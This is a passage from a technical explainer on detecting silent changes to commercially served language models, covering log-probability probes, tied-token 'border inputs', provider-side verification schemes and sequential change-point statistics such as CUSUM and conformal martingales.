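The first two rows clearly differ in cost, but the difference in accuracy is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The costs assume one answer to each prompt per hour, so at that rate, collecting ten fresh answers to a prompt takes ten hours with any of these methods.

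The tests that deleted weights show the smallest change each method can catch more clearly than an average over easy and hard changes does. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was deleted. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed one in 16 deleted, and model equality testing needed half. Tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns from one conversation.

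LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little it changed the model. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But both kinds of training used the same very low learning rate, and developers commonly use a much higher one for LoRA, so a LoRA update in a real product may be easier to detect than it was in the benchmark.

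TinyChange also leaves out quantization and system prompt edits, which both matter in practice. A new system prompt puts different text in front of the "x", so it should usually shift the probabilities, but the benchmark results don't show how reliably tracking would detect the change.

### Four months of hourly probes

Because the probes cost so little, Chauvin and colleagues sent them every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. Some endpoints joined late or left early, so the total was 42.8 endpoint-years. With a strict alarm threshold of 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, since the same change appeared on the free and paid versions of a model.

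Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because the weights are public and fixed. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly served closed models in the study, had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint-year, compared with about 1.1 for the other seven providers. OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years.

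Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about them in summer 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count could include false alarms, and it certainly leaves out changes too small to pass such a strict threshold.

The method's main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. The researchers sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the probes more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. At the same prices, this would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

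### Prompts with two tied answers

A second method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most probable next tokens are almost exactly tied. For most prompts, one token is much more probable than the others, so at temperature 0 the answer never varies and a small change in the weights has no visible effect. For a border input, rounding errors determine which token the model picks, as they did between "know" and "have" in Yuan and colleagues' example, so both tokens appear when the monitor repeats the prompt. Even a slight change to the weights usually makes one token clearly more probable, and the other stops appearing.

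A low temperature makes this probe sensitive because each token's score is divided by the temperature, $T$, before being converted to a probability. Suppose two tokens are tied and a change raises one score by 0.01. At $T = 1$, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At $T = 0.001$, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For small changes, the error rate of the best possible test depends on the number of samples, the size of the change and one further quantity, a signal-to-noise ratio:

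$$SNR^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^{\top} J^{\top}\, \Sigma(p)\, J\, h, \qquad \Sigma(p) = \text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

Here $h$ is the direction in which the weights change, $J$ records how strongly each token's score responds to each weight, and $p$ is the list of token probabilities. In words, the signal is how unevenly the change moves the scores of tokens that the model might actually produce, and the noise is the randomness of drawing one token at a time. When only two tokens matter, the formula reduces to

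$$SNR^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is now the probability of the first token and $d$ is how far the change moves the two scores apart. With a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.25 however low the temperature is, so dividing by $T^2$ makes the ratio grow without limit. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$ does, and the ratio falls to zero. With $d = 1$, the values are:

| Temperature | Tied scores | Scores 1 apart |
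|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

The number of samples a test needs is inversely proportional to this ratio. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 therefore means a tied prompt needs one hundredth as many samples, but it makes nearly all other prompts useless.

Exact ties are fairly common because computers round scores to a limited number of digits, and because a server's ordinary noise can reverse the order of two very close scores. If scores could take any value, exact ties should almost never happen.

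### Finding and using border inputs

To find border inputs, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. Three tries identify 75% of prompts with two equally likely answers. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, finding each one takes about 400 requests. Chauvin and colleagues tested 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints. Including models that always reason before they answer raised this to 78%. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so the first token was never visible.

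Border inputs for one endpoint often aren't border inputs for another, even when both serve the same model. A border input at one provider was only somewhat more likely than other prompts to be one at another provider serving the same model (an odds ratio of 2.4). Between different models, there was almost no association (1.07). In an earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 50 border inputs when Anthropic served it, but nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock revealed none. A monitor therefore has to search each endpoint separately. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* notes that it may also have to repeat the search after every change, because the old ties are gone. The paper's own method uses the same prompts for every endpoint but needs 800 short requests per check.

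The monitor samples each border input 50 times to record how often each token appears. Later it samples them again and measures the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. If the model used to answer a prompt with each of two tokens half the time and now answers with only one, the distance is 0.5.

On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, five border inputs sampled three times each reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year. Model equality testing at temperature 0 reached only 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs still had an AUC of 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The $2.2 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour, whereas the $0.14 for log-probability tracking pays for one request an hour. Tracking would cost about $1.40 at ten requests an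 hour, so the two methods are similar in price, and the choice between them depends mostly on whether the endpoint returns log probabilities.

### Why three samples of one prompt are not enough

The weakness of border inputs is that an unchanged model can look changed by luck. If two tokens are evenly tied and the monitor takes three fresh samples, all three are the same token with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 25\%$$

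A monitor that alerted whenever one of the two tokens was missing would therefore give a false alarm in 25% of checks on an unchanged model if it used one prompt, and in 76% if it used five. Uneven ties would cause more false alarms. If one token normally appears 90% of the time, all three samples will be that token 73% of the time.

Combining the prompts solves most of the problem. If nothing has changed, the chance that at least four of five evenly tied prompts each return the same token every time is about 1.6%. A monitor that checks once a day and requires this result on two days in a row would raise a false alarm on about one pair of days in 4,000, if the days are independent. Taking more samples of one prompt also helps, since ten samples are all alike only 0.2% of the time. But Chauvin and colleagues found that five prompts sampled ten times each did better than one prompt sampled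 50 times. One likely reason is that a change may leave a given prompt's tie intact, in which case sampling that prompt more often would not reveal the change.

In the field test, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using five border inputs for nearly all of them. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, including Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The company's public changelog shows that it began redirecting requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B, which is twice the size, on January 29, 2026. Two of the other endpoints served DeepSeek-V3-0324 through other companies, and may have made a replacement that Together had announced for its own endpoint six days earlier.

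The match with the changelog confirms that the method finds real changes in commercial endpoints, but it is weak evidence of sensitivity because almost any test would detect a completely different model. Eight changes in about 3.3 endpoint-years is 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The rates may differ because border inputs detect changes that the stricter alarm rule missed, but the second study also concentrated on the cheapest endpoints. Eight events are also too few for a precise estimate.

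### A change in the system or in its behavior

Probes this sensitive show that something in the deployed model has changed, but not that its behavior has changed noticeably. One of the suspected changes in the log-probability study was at the provider Chutes, where the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. In December 2025, the monitoring system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints* flagged an endpoint at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Both alarms were correct, but neither is evidence that the model had become less helpful or more flattering.

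Some endpoints change so often that an alarm is almost uninformative. In November 2025, the same system monitored several companies that served the model Kimi K2. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, detected none. *Behavioral Fingerprints* attributes this kind of instability to providers that spread requests over different hardware and software. A monitor has to treat that mixture as the endpoint's normal state.

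For a model with an unusual persona, it makes sense to run the cheap border-input probes every hour and the behavioral probes when an alarm goes off. Chauvin and colleagues recommend a similar split. Suppose the border inputs of the model that hedges 38% of the time all collapse overnight. The monitor would then repeat its hedging probes. If the rate is still close to 38%, it can keep the behavioral baseline and look for new border inputs. If the rate is 29%, the model's hedging has changed, and the time of the alarm shows when the change happened to within about a day.

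The probes can miss some changes because they test only the first token of the answer to a very short prompt. If a provider encouraged the model to stop earlier, its answers would get shorter, but the first token might stay the same. The probes would also have missed the 2026 caching bug in Claude Code, because each probe starts a fresh session.

### Checks that need the provider's help

A provider that wants to prove its model is unchanged, or to find its own faults, can do much better than an outsider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes audits that a customer can run alone from verification schemes in which the provider takes part. The schemes give stronger guarantees but need data from inside the system, such as the model's activations or the random numbers it used.

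Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the random numbers. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random amount to each token's score and taking the highest total. The amounts come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. A verifier with the weights and the seed can therefore work out which token should have come next. The method, Token-DiFR, scores the token $t$ that the provider actually returned by how far it falls short of the winner:

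$$\delta = \max_i (z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $g_i$ is its random amount. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and random amounts of 0.3 and 0.5, at a temperature of 1. Their totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the provider should return the second. If it returned the first, $\delta$ is only 0.1, and a small rounding difference could explain it. Large values of $\delta$ are rare in honest runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 had a $\delta$ above 0.12.

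More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, so there is little ordinary variation to obscure a fault. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. With a few thousand tokens, it detected subtler reductions in precision, of the kind that the tests on text mostly missed. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that made the software ignore the model's scores for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the top few. For one of their models, the average of $\delta$ did not detect the mildest version of this bug, but a statistic that counted only the largest values detected it with 10,000 tokens. The compiler bug that degraded Claude in 2025 was a fault of this type, since it was intermittent and affected how tokens were chosen.

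At temperature 0, sampling uses no random numbers, so anyone with the weights can run the check without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and SiliconFlow were close to the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but at least two of them were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could pass the check by serving the proper model only at temperature 0. Only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights can run the check on a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

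In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a compressed sample of the model's activations. For every 32 tokens of output, it keeps the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding affects these least, and packs them into 258 bytes. A verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed substantially in size. When the researchers added a short hidden prompt telling the model to praise tacos, at least 67 differed that much. A check like this would very likely have exposed Grok's altered system prompt in May 2025 if someone had recomputed its answers with the approved prompt.

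In these experiments, the scheme made no errors in distinguishing models, prompts and two levels of numerical precision. Ong and colleagues expect more trouble with 8-bit formats, minor prompt edits and slight fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues raise a more basic objection: matching activations prove only that the right model processed the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run that answer once through the expensive model to produce the record. Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees about the computation but are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days.

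The most direct solution is to remove the ordinary variation. Software is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same output whatever other requests share its batch. This property made all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how it was added to SGLang, a widely used serving program. On fixed hardware and software, verification then only requires running the request again and checking that the answers are the same.

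The main obstacle to deterministic output has been the loss of speed. In one experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests, and making one of them deterministic cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. Newer methods slow the server much less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed instead of changing the arithmetic, and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, while the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program, more than doubles it. *Detent* (2026) identifies a remaining gap. Serving software also chooses which routines to run based on the batch, and two routines that are each consistent may still give different results.

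If providers adopted deterministic serving, the search for border inputs would stop working, because repeating a prompt would always give the same token. A monitor could instead store the answers to a few hundred one-token prompts. The top two tokens would be nearly tied on some of these prompts, and the monitor wouldn't need to identify which. A single different answer would prove that something had changed, though the cause could be a routine driver update.

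## Detecting a change in a continuous stream of measurements

The tests described so far compare two samples, but a monitor that checks a model every hour makes thousands of comparisons a year. If the hourly tests are independent and each has a 5% false positive rate, an unchanged model triggers a false alarm every 20 hours on average, and 71% of days have at least one.

A stricter test reduces false alarms. To get about one a year, each hourly test needs a significance level of 1 in 8,760. But a test this strict detects only large changes, because it judges each hour separately, and a small rise in refusals that lasts for days may not be significant in any one hour. Pooling all the answers since monitoring began and retesting the growing pool every hour at the 5% level also fails. Each retest adds another chance of a false alarm, so one becomes nearly certain in the long run, and if a change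 comes late, the many answers from before it dilute its effect.

Change-point methods use the average run length, which is the mean time until an alarm when nothing has changed, instead of the false positive rate. Instead of power, they use the detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that any detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. A detector can also have a long average run length and still raise false alarms early quite often, if it runs for a very long time in the remaining cases. The detectors they propose limit the chance of early false alarms. If the guaranteed average is 10,000 observations, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 is at most 10%.

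### Adding up the evidence

The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is after the change and before it. The monitor keeps a running sum that starts at zero and can't go below it:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

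Here $x_t$ is the latest observation, and $f_0$ gives its probability if the model is unchanged and $f_1$ if it has changed. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose a model normally refuses 4% of a set of probes, and we want to detect a rise to 8%. A refusal adds $\ln(0.08/0.04) = 0.693$ to the sum, and any other answer adds $\ln(0.92/0.96) = -0.043$. If the model refuses once, gives ten ordinary answers and refuses again, the sum goes from 0 to 0.69, falls to 0.27 and rises to 0.96. It takes about 16 ordinary answers to cancel one refusal. At a rate of 4%, refusals are 25 answers apart on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 8%, they are 12 or 13 answers apart on average, so the sum tends to rise.

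Without the floor at zero, a month of healthy answers would push the sum far below zero, and evidence of a new fault would first have to cancel that deficit. With the floor, the sum equals the strongest evidence for a change across all possible starting times, and the monitor has to store only one number. The last time the sum was at zero estimates when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to find where ordinary text ends and adversarial text begins within a single prompt.

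### How long between alarms, and how long to detect

The threshold $h$ sets the average run length. When nothing has changed, the ratio $f_1/f_0$ averages exactly 1, so the product of the ratios from successive queries has an expected value of 1. The chance that this product reaches $e^h$ before it falls below 1 is at most $e^{-h}$. If it falls below 1, a new attempt starts from 1. Each attempt takes at least one query, so the average run length is at least $e^h$. With $h = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, false alarms are at least 10,000 queries apart on average.

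After the change, the sum grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the new distribution can be distinguished from the old one:

$$D = 0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.04} + 0.92\ln\frac{0.92}{0.96} \approx 0.0163$$

The delay is roughly $h/D$, or 565 queries. If the same monitor were used on a model that normally refuses 20% of queries, a four-point rise to 24% would take about 1,930 queries to detect. Each refusal would add only 0.18, because refusals are common in that model and so are weaker evidence of a change. A high refusal rate doesn't cause false alarms as long as $f_0$ describes this model, but it makes a small rise harder to detect. A doubling from 20% to 40% would take only about 88 queries to detect.

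The bound on the run length is very cautious in this example. A closer approximation gives an average of nearly a million queries between false alarms and a delay of about 520 queries. A monitor who wants an average of only 10,000 queries between false alarms can lower the threshold to about 4.7, which cuts the delay to about 240 queries. Simulating the healthy model to choose the threshold is therefore worthwhile if the monitor knows that model's refusal rate well.

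If CUSUM's assumptions hold, no detector can do much better. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that, for a long average run length $\gamma$, the worst-case delay (the delay under the least favorable change time and the least favorable observations before it) can't be much shorter than $\ln\gamma / D$, and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Both results assume independent observations and exact knowledge of $f_0$ and $f_1$, which nobody has for a language model.

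### Other charts

Walter Shewhart's control charts, from the 1920s, are older and simpler. The monitor judges each batch of observations by itself, as in the hourly test. Suppose it counts refusals in batches of 100 queries and raises an alarm at 13 or more. False alarms then occur about once every 546,000 queries, and a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 1,800 queries to detect. CUSUM detects the same rise in less than a third as many queries, with fewer false alarms. But a Shewhart chart doesn't require the monitor to specify $f_1$, and it catches a drastic change in the first full batch.

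An exponentially weighted moving average lies between the two. After each observation, the monitor updates an average:

$$E_t = (1-w)E_{t-1} + w\,x_t$$

With $w = 0.01$, an answer from 100 queries ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one. A small $w$ is better for detecting small, lasting changes, and a large $w$ is better for sudden ones. Wang and Xie also describe a form of CUSUM that uses such an average to update its estimate of the new rate with each answer.

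The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same likelihood ratio as CUSUM but adds up the evidence for every possible starting time instead of taking the strongest:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$$

An alarm at $R_t \geq 10{,}000$ guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000. In practice it performs much like CUSUM.

### A habit that looks like a change

CUSUM is fragile when $f_0$ is wrong. Suppose the monitor assumes that a model refuses 4% of the probes, perhaps because its sister model does, but this model has always refused 6%. The sum then rises by 0.0016 per query on average and reaches the threshold with no change at all. Any steady rate above about 5.8% has this effect, and even a smaller error is expensive:

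| Model's true, steady refusal rate | Average number of queries before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 4% | about 990,000 |
| 5% | about 18,500 |
| 6% | about 2,200 |
| 8% | about 520 |

A short baseline easily produces such an error. A model with a true refusal rate of 5% will refuse 20 or fewer of 500 probes about 18% of the time, which gives a measured baseline of 4% or less. Reducing the standard error of the baseline to 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,600 answers. A small baseline error matters more here than in a single comparison, because the sum adds it again with every query.

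Borrowing settings from another model can also make a detector miss real changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, in long dialogues with and without a deliberate drift. CUSUM caught the drift in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on a different score caught it in 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. When the models also carried their accumulated conversation history, performance began to decline at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline.

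The shape of the assumed distribution matters as well as its average. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses change-point detection to find the token at which a model starts making things up within a single answer. A CUSUM that assumed bell curves for 33 measurements of the model took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3.

### When nobody knows what the change will be

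The post-change distribution $f_1$ is rarely known either. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 8% stays near zero if the rate falls to 1%, so monitoring requires at least a second sum to detect a fall.

The generalized likelihood ratio procedure tries every possible new rate as well as every possible starting time, and uses whichever combination fits the data best:

$$G_t = \max_{k \le t}\; \sup_{\theta} \sum_{i=k}^{t} \ln\frac{f_1(x_i, \theta)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

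Here $k$ is the starting time and $\theta$ is the new rate. For simple measurements such as counts, the method's delay comes close to Lorden's limit without anyone specifying the change. It requires a known $f_0$ and a known type of distribution. The calculation usually grows with the length of the record, so monitors often search only a recent window. For the smallest change of interest, the window must be at least $\ln\gamma/D$ long, which is 565 queries in the refusal example.

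Whole answers don't follow any simple distribution, so the likelihood ratio can't be calculated. Kernel methods replace it with the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure of distance between samples that Gao and colleagues used to audit endpoints. Wang and Xie describe a version that compares the latest block of observations with many blocks from a healthy reference set, averages the distances, and divides by their usual standard deviation. It assumes nothing about the form of either distribution, but it needs a large reference set and independent observations. Its average run length is calculated by approximation, and Wang and Xie call the analysis of its detection delay an open question.

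### Detectors with a guarantee for every case

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, found a way to guarantee the average run length without a known $f_0$. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence, $M_t$, that can't be negative and grows slowly enough when nothing has changed. At any time $\tau$ that a monitor might choose to stop, it has to satisfy

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

If the alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches 10,000, the average value of $M_t$ at the alarm is at least 10,000, so the average time until the alarm must also be at least 10,000. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both satisfy this condition when their $f_0$ is correct. The condition can also cover a whole class of healthy behavior, and the observations don't have to be independent or identically distributed.

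Shin and colleagues illustrate their method with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using only the point difference in each game. They define the old state as an average difference of at most −1 and the new one as an average above 1, and assume that no game is decided by more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detects an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

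A monitor could define a healthy model as one whose chance of refusing the next probe is never above 6%, whatever happened before. The guarantee then holds for a model that refuses 4% of probes in the morning and 6% in the afternoon, and for one whose refusal rate the monitor hasn't measured precisely. But using 6% instead of 4% as the healthy rate raises the delay for detecting an 8% refusal rate from about 565 queries to about 2,850.

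Conformal test martingales don't need any limit on the healthy rate. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues start by giving each observation a score, which for a language model could be the length of an answer. They then find where each new score ranks among all the scores so far, as a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets against this by multiplying an imaginary stake by

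$$1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1 for a bet on high ranks, −1 for a bet on low ranks and 0 for no bet. A rank of 0.9 multiplies the stake by 1.4 if the bet was on high ranks. Evenly spread ranks leave the stake unchanged on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%, however long the monitor continues. This is the same kind of guarantee as in Richter and colleagues' betting test, and much stronger than an average run length.

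But the stake tends to shrink while the model is healthy, and after a long quiet period it must recover before it can reach the threshold. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions, which compare the current stake with its value at every earlier time. These guarantee only an average run length. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, without restarts, even these standard versions can have a detection delay that grows in proportion to the length of the healthy record. Their own detectors learn the score from the data and start a new bet at every step, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. In one simulation with a fixed score, restarting the bets made detection about 350 times faster for the changes that came latest.

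The choice of score can matter more than the choice of procedure. Vovk and colleagues tested their detectors on a stream of white wines that switched to red, scoring each wine by a model's error in predicting its quality. With the errors of a neural network, the median delay was 51 to 55 wines across the three procedures. With the absolute errors of another type of model, it was 562 to 721 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm.

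All conformal methods of this kind assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the healthy observations wouldn't change their joint distribution. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for using sequential alarms to monitor refusals, hallucinations and other behavior in deployed models, but says exchangeability is hard to justify there. Users adapt to earlier answers, and tools and long conversations create feedback. Using fixed probes in fresh sessions avoids most of these problems, but server load can still change between day and night.

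*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for live traffic that weights earlier observations differently so that it can adapt to a mild shift in the inputs. Its main example is a hospital model that predicts the risk of sepsis. The detector adapts if the patients become somewhat younger, but raises an alarm if the relation between age and risk changes. Its guarantee depends on estimating the shift in inputs correctly. The method also requires the patients' actual outcomes, which makes it hard to apply to a chatbot, because users' questions seldom come with a correct answer.

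### Learning what to look for

These methods still require someone to choose the score. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the detector change its score as observations arrive. At each step, it uses the observations so far to estimate what has changed, and bets that the next observation will show the same change. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions. When the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%, this version soon converged on the question of whether a review mentioned the atmosphere, and it detected the change faster than the other practical detectors they compared.

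To keep the bets fair, the detector compares each new score with the average score in a set of healthy examples. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is right only in the limit as this set grows, but 30 examples were enough in their tests. That is encouraging for a newly deployed model, but it may not apply to rare behavior. If a model refuses 4% of the time, a set of 30 answers has a 29% chance of containing no refusals.

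They also tested the method on a real change, a known update to the AI model that drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers used notes and edits from the rheumatology department from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive detectors found the change much faster than those with a fixed score. The questions that the language model proposed also showed that doctors were restructuring the notes less often and deleting less unnecessary text, which agreed with what the rheumatologists themselves reported. The two fastest detectors used embeddings, either alone or combined with the questions. Both were faster than the questions alone, probably because the update had altered the whole structure of the notes. Since the stream included the doctors' edits, a change in the doctors could in principle also have triggered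 an alarm.

### Correlated measurements and daily cycles

Measurements taken close together often share a cause, such as a busy server. If each measurement correlates at 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with every further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be if the measurements were independent. A CUSUM that assumes independence, designed to detect small changes with a threshold of 9.2, will then raise false alarms nearly 200 times as often as it should. Tripling the threshold removes the excess false alarms but roughly triples the delay in detecting a real change.

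CUSUM can handle correlation if the monitor knows its form, because $f_0$ and $f_1$ can give the probability of each observation in view of the earlier ones. Usually it is simpler to combine measurements that share a cause. The model that hedges 38% of the time has a true rate that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, so its answers on any one day are not independent evidence. The monitor can feed in one rate per day instead, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points including measurement error. For a fall of $\delta$ points in a bell-shaped measurement with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum grows each day by

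$$D = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

on average. A fall of 3 points gives 0.9, so CUSUM takes about ten days to detect it at a threshold of 9.2. The average run length is then at least 10,000 days, or 27 years. If one false alarm a year is acceptable, a threshold of 5.9 reduces the delay to about a week. A comparison of single days with a 30-day baseline would raise an alarm on only about a quarter of the faulty days, and would do so at the price of a false alarm every 20 days.

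A daily cycle can cause false alarms even when the baseline average is right. Suppose a model refuses 2% of the probes at night and 6% during the day, for an average of 4%. If the monitor sends 5,000 probes in each half of the day, the sum will usually reach the threshold during the day, because at 6% this takes only about 2,200 probes. With 500 probes in each half, the sum will usually fall back to zero overnight before reaching the threshold, so probing more often makes false alarms more likely. The monitor can avoid them by using a separate $f_0$ for each hour, taken from the same hour on earlier days, though this requires a much longer baseline. It can then check the threshold by replaying whole days of healthy data in random order and counting the alarms, since whole days preserve both the cycle and the correlation within each day.

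### Frozen and rolling baselines

Over months, the operator of a monitor also has to decide whether to update its baseline. A frozen baseline becomes outdated, so a harmless move to new servers, for example, may set off alarms indefinitely. A rolling baseline, which always covers the most recent weeks, avoids this but can miss slow drift. Suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 4% by 0.1 points a week, and the monitor compares 2,000 answers each week with the four weeks before. The difference is always about 0.25 points, half the standard error of a single week, so the comparison will hardly ever detect the rise, even though the refusal rate doubles in 40 weeks. With a frozen baseline, the difference would exceed three standard errors by week 20.

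In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrated both failures in a simulation. Five AI agents based on GPT-4o-mini questioned one another about 50 facts, ten of which changed over time, and stored what they learned. At each step, the researchers summarized the agents' answers as a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. When the limits were set from an early, fixed period, the chart repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned. When the limits were set from the latest 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within them.

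Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving bad answers. The rolling chart raised clear alarms when the change was abrupt. When it was gradual, the limits moved with the behavior and the number mostly stayed inside them, while the other agents became less accurate and stayed that way. The researchers proved that a sufficiently slow change can always go undetected by rolling limits of this kind, and they conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off. Conformal methods have a similar weakness. In some of Vovk and colleagues' runs, the evidence of a change stopped growing once the detector had processed enough red wine that red wine counted as normal.

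In the largest field study of commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a rolling baseline. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly log-probability readings with the previous 24 and reported only very large gaps. After a sudden change, the gap is largest one day later and disappears after two days, when both windows contain only the new model. If a change were spread evenly over a month, the gap would never exceed about a thirtieth of the total change. The study's 37 suspected changes therefore include only abrupt ones. Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring CUSUM as an alternative.

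A monitor can keep both baselines, since storing old answers costs almost nothing. The combination of alarms then helps to explain what happened:

| Frozen baseline | Rolling baseline | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A recent, sudden change |
| Alarm | No alarm | Slow drift, or an older change that the rolling baseline has absorbed |
| No alarm | Alarm | A return to the original behavior, such as a rollback, or a false alarm |

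This doesn't remove the trade-off that Helm and colleagues describe, because an alarm from the frozen baseline alone can't show whether the drift is harmless. Someone has to compare old and new answers to decide that. If the change is acceptable, the monitor can start a new frozen baseline, but it should record the reason and keep the old one so that the cumulative effect of individually acceptable changes stays visible. The rolling baseline should leave out the latest week or two and any period under investigation. Otherwise, a fault starts to count as normal before the detector has time to find it.

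## The cost of false alarms and where to set the threshold

How much evidence a monitor should require before alerting someone depends partly on how often models really change. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. A monitor that tests one endpoint every hour, or 8,760 times a year, at the 5% significance level will raise about 438 false alarms. With 0.86 changes a year, only about one alarm in 500 will be real.

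At the 0.1% level, the monitor gets about 8.8 false alarms a year. Even if it catches every real change, the share of alarms that are real is only

$$\frac{0.86}{0.86 + 8.76} \approx 9\%$$

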